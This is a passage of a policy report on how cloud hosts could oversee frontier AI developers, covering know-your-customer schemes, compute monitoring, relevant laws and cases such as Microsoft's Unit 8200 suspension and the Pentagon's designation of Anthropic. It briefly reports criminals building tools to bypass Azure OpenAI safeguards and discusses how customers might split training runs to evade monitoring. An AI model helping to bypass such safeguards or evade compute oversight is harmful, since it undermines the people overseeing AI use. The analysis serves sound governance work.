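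But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's rivals. Forlini quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that help them compete. A host in this position might be too lenient with a developer it has invested in, or use a safety rule as a pretext for holding back a competitor. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a suspension had a commercial motive, particularly if the evidence of the breach was confidential.

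### How much one host can withhold

Having several hosts makes a developer harder to discipline, partly because most of its computing power doesn't serve customers. If one host withdraws, the developer can pause some research and use those chips to answer customers. Let w be the share of its computing power that the host supplied and c the share it needs for customers. Its customers lose service only if

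c > 1 − w

OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference in 2025, so it could have lost a host that supplied up to half of the total and still had enough chips to serve its customers. If Anthropic needs one third for inference, it could lose a host that supplied up to two thirds. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about 52% of Anthropic's capacity by power at the end of 2025, with a range of 35% to 70%. On the central estimate, Anthropic could have lost all of them and still served its customers, though its research would have suffered badly. Anthropic has added several large suppliers since then.

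The calculation treats all chips as interchangeable, but a model prepared for Trainium chips needs different software to run well on TPUs or Nvidia chips. Anthropic has spent years building a system that assigns work to different chips at different clouds, which according to Forlini helps reduce its dependence on any one supplier. A smaller developer without such a system would find a sudden move much harder. Customers who buy Claude through Bedrock would lose access if Amazon withdrew, unless they opened accounts elsewhere.

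Replacement capacity is also scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. The 29% of chips outside the five hyperscalers came to about 5.8 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, twice what OpenAI and Anthropic used together. But other customers were already using most of these chips, some were in China, and many were in clusters too small to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so even a few months without a major supplier would hold back its research considerably.

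A single host can more credibly threaten to slow a developer's progress than to interrupt its public service. From 2027, SpaceX will be able to end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, apparently without having to prove a breach. Anthropic would then have about three months to find other chips or cut back its research.

Stopping a large developer altogether would require most of its hosts to act together. For Anthropic in late 2026, those would include at least Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and possibly the companies behind its leased equipment. Stopping Google or Meta would require persuading the company to act against itself.

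### Models that never reach the public

Cloud hosts cover developers' internal use of unreleased models, which front-end services miss. When an OpenAI researcher asks an unreleased model to write some code, the request goes from the company's internal tools to its rented chips. It needs no public website or customer account, so a service like Cloudflare is normally not involved. A rule that took effect only when a developer released a model, or that applied only to models on Bedrock, would not cover this use either.

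This internal use is growing quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month. Companies may record such work as research in their accounts, even though the chips are doing inference. Anthropic's spending on customers is therefore a poor guide to how much its models are running, and a regulator who monitored only public traffic could miss much of that activity.

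The company that rents out the chips is sometimes the only outsider with physical control over the machines running an unreleased model, even if it can see little of what the model does. When Google, Meta or SpaceXAI runs such a model in its own data centres, no outside company has that control.

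## Proposals and laws that give cloud providers duties over AI customers

A company can rent hundreds of thousands of chips to an AI developer without having to find out what the developer does with them. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed several duties that would change this. Most borrow from the rules that make banks check who their customers are.

### Know-your-customer checks

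*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies investigate any customer who uses enough computing power to train a frontier model.

1. The government sets a threshold, measured in operations (single calculations). Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models in 2023.
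2. The provider adds up each customer's chip hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into operations.
3. The provider's software raises a warning when a customer reaches, say, 50% and then 80% of the threshold.
4. The provider collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It checks these details against government registers and asks in general terms what the computing power is for.
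5. If the customer fits a profile that the government considers high-risk, the provider reports it. Warning signs might include unexplained funding or a request for far more computing power than the best current models need.
6. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.

The provider could do all this without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more. But they also expected the computing power needed for training to double every six to 12 months, so a fixed threshold would go out of date. A threshold set at GPT-4's level would cover many more customers today than the handful it would have covered in 2023.

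Banking also shows that such a duty has little effect unless someone enforces it against the providers. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports from other banks rose sharply.

Heim and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in 2024, in which a provider acts as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models from theft. Heim and colleagues judged that the usual precautions would stop most opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers, so frontier models might need stricter standards. As a record keeper, the provider stores data on who used how much computing power, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer after an incident.

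A provider acting as a verifier compares customers' statements with their use of the machines. If a developer said it was training several models, each too small to need reporting to the government, the provider would check whether the chips were working together on one large model. A provider acting as an enforcer could, for example, withhold large amounts of computing power until the developer showed that it had notified the government or obtained approval.

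Heim and colleagues also wanted customers to be able to appeal and regulators to inspect the providers, which might need licences. They suggested extra outside scrutiny when a provider has a stake in its customer's success, because the provider then has a reason to help the customer misreport.

### What a host can observe

How much a provider could verify depends on whether it rents out machines or runs the model itself. The table covers both cases, using Heim and colleagues' findings for rented machines and a service such as Amazon's Bedrock as an example of a provider that runs the model.

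| Information | Visible on rented machines? | Visible on the provider's own model service? | How a customer could hide it on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Yes | Yes | False documents or a shell company |
| Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes | Yes, since the provider allocates the chips | Almost impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Yes | Changing how the software runs, usually at a cost in speed |
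| How hard each chip is working | Often | Yes | Changing how the software runs, usually at a cost in speed |
| Model, code and training data | Not normally | The model, but not how the developer trained it | Already hidden |
| Prompts and answers | No | Yes, though contracts limit when staff may look | Already hidden |

On rented machines, the measurements in the middle rows are the best clues to what a customer is running. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks. They exchange data with one another in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet, whereas a service that answers users' questions has steady traffic in and out. Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud companies and found that many already collect such measurements to improve their services.

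Software can learn to recognise these patterns. In one experiment using records of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT supercomputer, a program identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job involved. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied and that some customers would try to disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate could be too high.

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are undeclared training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. The software would catch nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 50 innocent jobs, so five out of six alarms would be false. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to combine the software with customers' own declarations and to ask questions before reporting anyone.

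Even a provider that runs the model itself learns little about what happened before the model arrived, including how carefully the developer tested it.

### Why a compute threshold suits training better than inference

A provider can estimate the size of a training run from information it mostly has already:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 34% of that speed, it performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). A run of 10²⁶ operations, the US government's 2023 reporting threshold, would therefore take about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues' figure of around 60,000, under the same assumptions, looks too high. Either way, a customer has to negotiate such an order with the provider's sales staff well in advance,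 so the provider has time to make checks.

Inference takes about two operations per parameter (a number the model learns in training) for each token (a word or piece of a word). If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and it would take 500 billion such answers to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. To the host, a single answer that helped someone make a weapon would look like about a second of work by one chip. A homework app with enough users could eventually pass the threshold without doing anything dangerous.

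Total inference therefore mostly measures how popular a model is. It is still useful if regulators already know that a model is dangerous, because the amount of computing power limits how many copies can run and how fast they work, as Heim and colleagues point out. They suggest that rules for models in use could also depend on whether a model can access the internet and act without close supervision. A company that only rents out chips generally can't observe either, so the developer or a provider running its own model service would have to apply such rules.

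Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme. This omission matters more now than it did in 2023, because newer models can produce better answers by doing more computing for each question. That makes it harder to judge what they can do from the size of the original training run.

### American rules and bills

In January 2021, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 added duties specific to AI. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips, had to report the clusters' locations. Cloud providers had to tell the Department of Commerce when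 a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders' requirements for foreign customers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who bought through foreign resellers. Reports on training runs would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. The government could have ordered a provider to restrict access for an account or a whole country, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues note that the government had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model, and that the restrictions did not cover American customers.

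President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Trump's own 2021 order still called for identity checks, but in autumn 2025 *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) described the 2024 text as a draft.

In its last days, Biden's government had also issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. Large cloud companies could have built data centres abroad more freely if they met security and reporting conditions and kept most of their AI computing power in the United States and close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

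On the same day, the department warned that American companies might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer would use their computing power to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a provider that simply sees little of its customers' work has little information to act on.

The US Remote Access Security Act is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting chips that they aren't allowed to buy. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the bureau require licences for remote access to controlled chips when their use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's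 *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). On 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the new bill.

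Two other bills would do less. The Cloud Security Act, introduced a day later, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some safeguard against smuggling, such as a location check, but it does not address who rents them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill.

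By the middle of 2026, Congress had not required cloud providers to check an AI customer's identity or safety tests, and the 2024 draft was the closest any federal agency had come to doing so. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on AI chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The rule may have changed the requirements for rented chips. Either way, sanctions and the older export rules apply to cloud companies as they do to other businesses.

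All of these bills are meant to keep chips away from foreign adversaries. Even if Congress passed them all, Amazon would not have to check whether Anthropic had tested a model properly. Egan and Heim had argued against a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time but can't recall one it has sold.

### European and Chinese law

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the developer and sets no matching duty for a company that rented out the chips. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

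The nearest equivalent covers companies that distribute AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring. They must check that the system has the required documents and must not offer it if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. A cloud company could fall into this group by selling another firm's recruitment software. Another EU law, the Data Act, requires cloud companies to make it easier for customers to switch providers, including customers who want to leave a strict one.

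China makes more use of intermediaries. Its main rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, which may have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. App stores have to check some of this paperwork before they list an app. Chinese hosting companies have long had to refuse websites that lack a government registration. These checks don't require the host to understand what it is hosting, and the government decides who gets the registration. None of these checks involves monitoring training runs, though Lu cites policy discussions that suggest China may be considering measures based on computing power.

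### Privacy and the US Constitution

A law requiring American providers to monitor their customers could face a court challenge. Lu examined how far the government could go under two parts of the Constitution.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the state. It doesn't normally restrict private companies, but a company can become the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the government. Courts have generally allowed internet companies to scan accounts for child sexual abuse images, because the law requires them only to report the images they find, not to look for them, and they have their own business reasons for looking. Amazon doesn't currently search its customers' training data. If a law ordered it to, the government could not easily argue that Amazon was searching for its own reasons.

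Privacy protection also depends on the type of information. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that people have no right to privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Lu thinks the same reasoning covers billing records and chip hours. Encrypted code and data probably have more protection, because the customer has deliberately kept the provider from reading them. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption alone can't create a right to privacy. Lu replies that the Court has since given more weight to how much people reveal through technology they can hardly avoid, such as mobile phones.

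The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. The government can usually require them to disclose plain facts, such as who rented 40,000 chips and for how long. Lu argues that the 2024 draft went further, because it would have required providers to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Forcing a provider to write software that broke its own encryption would be even harder to justify, since some courts have treated computer code as speech. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted its help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never settled the question.

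Lu's conclusions are predictions, because courts have not yet ruled on how these principles apply to AI computing. They don't affect most of Egan and Heim's scheme, which relies on identities and chip hours, but they are a much bigger problem for any plan that requires a host to inspect its customers' models. Lu acknowledges that the information that is easiest to collect lawfully may be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Lu's legal objection is weaker when a provider runs the model itself, because the provider already handles the prompts and has its own reasons to look for abuse.

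Developers also have commercial reasons to keep hosts from seeing their models, especially hosts that build competing ones. Confidential computing may help. The chip runs software in a sealed area that even the chip's owner can't read, then produces a signed statement about what it ran. A developer could use this statement to prove, without revealing the model, that it had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues considered the technique promising in 2024 but said that nobody had fully proved it in commercial use. The statement also wouldn't show whether the test was any good.

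### Evasion, cost and foreign clouds

A customer could divide a training run among several providers so that none of them saw enough to report it. Money launderers do the same with cash, keeping deposits below the $10,000 that triggers a report from an American bank. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it with each. The rule behind this is:

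number of providers needed > size of the run ÷ threshold

The reply works for a run of 10²⁷ operations and a threshold of 10²⁶, but a developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ would need only two providers to keep each share below the threshold. Using several providers has also become normal since 2024. Anthropic, for example, had at least nine outside suppliers in late 2026, for ordinary business reasons. The main obstacle to splitting a run is that chips in different places exchange data more slowly.

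Providers could catch more of these cases by comparing their customer lists. Because they are competitors, sharing this information could break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. They also mention a method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the rest.

Banks' experience suggests that the checks could be expensive. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. But banks have to check millions of customers, while a scheme for frontier AI would apply to very few. The 2024 draft lost this advantage by requiring identity checks on all foreign cloud customers, however little they used. Fixed costs would also be a greater burden for small cloud companies, which could push more business towards the largest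 ones.

Customers who wanted to avoid American checks could rent chips abroad. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could export advanced chips only to countries that adopted similar rules, much as banks in a country that ignores money-laundering standards can lose easy access to the American banking system. They admit that this could harm American chipmakers and would work only while the allies stayed ahead in chip technology. Customers in friendly countries might also object to an American company reporting on them to the American government, so Heim and colleagues propose that the provider report instead to the customer's own government, which could share some of the information.

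### Rules for developers and what hosts could add

Most current rules apply to developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

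The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which provide much of the computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic, are not among the six.

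California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's work quickly. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, passed a year later, kept duties for developers but dropped those for cluster operators.

Developers know far more about their models than hosts do, so duties on hosts would be a poor replacement for these rules, but they could help to enforce the rules. A regulator may not know that a developer exists until it announces a model, but a cloud company would notice if an unfamiliar customer rented 40,000 chips for three months. Hosts could also give auditors a record of chip hours that the developer can't alter, which auditors could use to check whether the developer had left a large training run out of its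 reports.

Hosts could also penalize the largest developers by refusing to rent them more chips, which would hurt them much more than a fine. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 13 minutes of that spending.

The simplest version would require a host to ask for a current audit certificate before supplying a developer with more chips. The host would only have to check that the certificate was genuine, as a Chinese hosting company checks a website's registration, and refusing more chips would not interrupt service to the developer's existing customers. But the check would be useful only if the audit was sound. It would also have little effect on Google, Meta and SpaceX, which run most of their models on their own machines. For such companies, Heim and colleagues suggest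 whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator.

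## When access to AI services has been cut off

Cloud companies and AI developers already cut off customers under their own terms of service, though American law doesn't yet require a cloud company to turn away an AI customer over safety. In 2026, the US government tried to separate one AI developer from the companies that host it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a later Guardian article, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. The archive was in a Dutch data centre, and intelligence officers could play back and analyse the calls.

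Microsoft's standard terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company announced an inquiry, for which it hired the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators did not look at the recordings, because Microsoft promises not to open customers' content in this kind of review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees that the company's financial statements, emails and internal documents supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

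On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry had a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. Microsoft still provides it with other software, cloud services and AI tools such as translation.

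By the time Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's tools, seven weeks after the article, the recordings had probably gone. The unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon replied to the newspaper's questions. A host that investigates before it acts will often give a customer time to leave, particularly when the accusation first appears in a newspaper.

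Microsoft faced pressure from employees and investors, as well as protests at its headquarters and at one of its European data centres. The pressure continued after the suspension. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings. The head of Microsoft Israel left the same month after an internal investigation, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that Microsoft's final report doesn't mention the departure.

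Microsoft has since begun strengthening its checks on national security contracts and has given employees a way to report misuse anonymously. The reporting channel could reveal more about how customers use its services than the contract checks do, because an engineer who helps a customer set up a system may learn what it is for without anyone opening the customer's files.

### Stolen accounts on Microsoft's OpenAI service

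Microsoft could see much more of what its next offenders were doing, because they were misusing models that it ran itself. According to the security news site teiss, Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that outsiders were getting into customers' accounts on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. The group had collected login credentials that customers had left publicly exposed online. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how some participants wrote tools to get around the service's safeguards, others sold access to those tools, and the buyers used them to make prohibited images, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

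Microsoft revoked the stolen access and in December 2024 sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. By late February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer suspects to the police. Some members of the group emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

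Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* relies on American statutes on computer fraud, copyright protection and trademark abuse, among others, so no special AI law was necessary. Microsoft also had strong reasons to act, since the group was using Microsoft's service without paying and in the names of Microsoft's customers.

A know-your-customer rule would have done little here. The accounts belonged to real customers who would have passed any identity check, and the check would have pointed investigators to the victims. The host needed to notice that an account was being used differently, which is practical only for a company that can see how people use the model.

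According to teiss, the group also appeared to have targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Cutting it off at Microsoft would therefore not have been enough unless the other providers had closed the same gaps, and Microsoft warned that such operations take persistence.

### Developers that cut off their own users

A developer can act against users that its chip supplier never sees. It can also exclude a whole class of customers in advance.

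In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other places where it doesn't sell. The ban applies wherever those companies operate. Before that, a Chinese group could get access through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic can enforce the ban by finding out who owns a company, without having to catch it misusing Claude, which makes the rule fairly similar to the ownership checks that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud providers.

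A company that buys Claude through Bedrock has an account with Amazon. Anthropic presumably needs Amazon's help to apply an ownership rule there, so a developer's policy can depend on how carefully its hosts check their customers.

In October 2026, OpenAI banned users for their conduct. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes two campaigns. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

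OpenAI could find both campaigns because it has the account records and the conversations. A company that only rents chips to OpenAI has neither. But banning an account doesn't remove articles already online, and people who invented seven journalists could probably open a new account under a false identity.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder for a developer to recognise. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

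Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms when the purpose is to build a competing model, so an accused company may have broken a contract without breaking a law. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was one factor among several.

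Even a developer that can read every request may not notice that one company is collecting answers through many accounts. If a company wants ten million answers and spreads its requests over 10,000 accounts, each account sends only 1,000, which is unremarkable for a business customer. Most of the questions could be harmless exercises in mathematics or programming. The developer has to connect the accounts, perhaps through shared payment details or very similar questions. If some accounts are on Bedrock and others on Google's cloud, it's possible that no single company has enough information to connect them.

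Anthropic's ownership rule can't stop a company that conceals its identity by using other people's accounts. Some of the copying may have happened before the rule, but the American advisory came a year after it, so the rule evidently hadn't solved the problem.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to use its power over military suppliers to isolate Anthropic. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, wanted contract terms that would let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

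On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic under two laws.

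| Government measure | What it prohibited | Outcome by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order, 27 February | Any use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | A California court found that it was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic, even unrelated to defence | The same court ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
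| Designation under an older procurement law | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | The same court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Use of Claude by the department, or by contractors in their work for it | An appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's order to contractors was the most dangerous for Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in the company and also supplied the military. Taken literally, the order would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between their military business and renting chips to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* reports a warning that losing every customer with defence contracts would be "a death blow" to the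 company.

The hosts read the restrictions much more narrowly. On 5 March Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Department of War and keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Google and Amazon took the same position the next day, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Amazon added that it was helping customers with defence work switch to other models on its cloud. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that all three answered through spokespeople rather than formal announcements.

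Microsoft went further on 10 March by supporting Anthropic in court. MLex's *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for restraining order against supply chain risk designation* (2026) quotes Microsoft's argument that without the order it would have to "act immediately to alter existing product and contract configurations". Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the department, so it was also protecting its own business.

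Other companies were more nervous. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge also pointed out that the department could enforce Hegseth's order without saying so, by denying further contracts to companies that ignored it.

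### Two courts and two laws

The California court suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public. The judge saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models. On the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the official who wrote the department's risk assessment emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract.

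Before using the older law, Hegseth had to find in writing that no milder measure would work and tell Congress which alternatives the department had considered. The judge found only boilerplate on the first point and nothing on the second. The department's own rules also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from the official who was negotiating with Anthropic.

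The appeals court in Washington applied the 2018 law and gave the department much more latitude. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, citing the risk of interfering with military decisions during an active conflict. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build future restrictions into Claude. They also found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

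On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. In the meantime, the department could continue removing Claude and excluding it from defence work, but had no legal basis for making contractors stop doing business with Anthropic altogether.

The two courts were partly concerned with different kinds of control. The evidence in California showed that Anthropic can't see the prompts that the military sends to Claude, and can't change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Its ban on autonomous weapons was only a contractual promise. The judges in Washington were worried about the control Anthropic has before it delivers a model, when it decides in training what the model will tend to refuse.

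A developer can therefore have less power over its own model than the company that hosts it. The military used Claude in the Maven Smart System, an intelligence tool that ran on Amazon's cloud. Amazon could presumably have stopped the model from running, whereas Anthropic could only have complained that the customer had broken its terms. Developers that want their safety conditions to apply inside other organisations' systems may need the host to enforce them.

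### Political use of a host's power

The attempt to isolate Anthropic is the best argument against making it easy for governments to cut off a developer through its cloud hosts. Anthropic won on the contractor ban partly because no law authorized the ban. A safety law that let officials order Amazon or Google to suspend a developer would give them that authority, and an official could use it to act on a political grievance by calling the grievance a safety concern.

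Courts can correct such an abuse, but not immediately. Anthropic waited 27 days for the first California order and six months for the final ruling there. Its hosts gave the courts time to act by reading Hegseth's order narrowly. If they had obeyed it in full from the first day, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power for those 27 days, and probably some customers for good.

A better law could require written evidence, notice to the developer and a hearing before any suspension, except in real emergencies. It could also limit the suspension to a particular model or use. The Pentagon case also gives some reason for caution, because the older law already had several safeguards and officials didn't follow them. Such safeguards depend on a court willing to examine the government's reasons, and the two courts differed over how closely to do so.

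Companies can misuse the same power without any government involvement. Lawfare describes Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 as evidence that private companies, too, can use "kill switches" to limit what a state does. Many people would welcome that in a case of mass surveillance but might object if a cloud company cut off a health ministry during a price dispute. Microsoft's terms provided no independent body to review its decision on Unit 8200.

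### What a host gains and loses

No cloud company in these cases suspended a frontier developer because its models were unsafe. These contracts are mostly confidential, so a host could have privately warned a developer or refused it extra capacity without outsiders knowing. But the cases do show which customers a host will act against. Microsoft acted against people who were stealing from it, and it disabled a few subscriptions of a government department that remained its customer. The three largest clouds kept serving Anthropic when the US government wanted to cut it off. Anthropic's contracts were worth tens of billions of dollars or more to each of them.

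A host that earns little from a website may drop it over a tiny legal risk, but a frontier developer pays far more. SpaceX's reported price for renting chips to Anthropic began at $1.25 billion a month. If SpaceX thought there was a 1% chance that a month's suspension would save it from a lawsuit, and had no other customer for the chips, the lawsuit would have to cost more than $125 billion to make the suspension worthwhile:

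0.01 × cost of the lawsuit > $1.25 billion

Chips are scarce, so SpaceX could probably rent some to someone else, which would lower the figure. But a host that owns part of the developer would also lose money on its investment. Hosts are therefore likely to be too quick to remove small customers and too slow to remove large ones.

But Google and Microsoft also have a competitive motive to cut off access, since they sell their own AI models and would gain if Anthropic's customers had to leave. Neither motive has much to do with how dangerous the model is.

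Those who think hosts would act responsibly point to liability, reputation and contracts. Microsoft's terms gave it the right to suspend Unit 8200, and once The Guardian had reported the breach, ignoring it would have shown other customers that Microsoft didn't enforce its terms. Employees and investors also pressed Microsoft to act. Courts might hold a host responsible if it kept renting chips to a developer after learning of a serious danger, and the host's lawyers could recommend caution without being certain that courts would.

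These pressures mostly begin after somebody has exposed the problem. Journalists could find sources who knew about a huge archive of phone calls, but they would have more trouble learning that a developer had skipped a safety test unless an employee came forward. Concern for its reputation can also discourage a host from acting, because other government customers might worry that Microsoft would disable their services too.

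A host can enforce its contract terms more precisely when it sells a finished service. Microsoft could switch off particular storage and AI subscriptions and leave the rest of the ministry's systems running. A company that rents chips to Anthropic has no separate subscription to cancel for each model.

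## Open-weight models and hosting outside the large clouds

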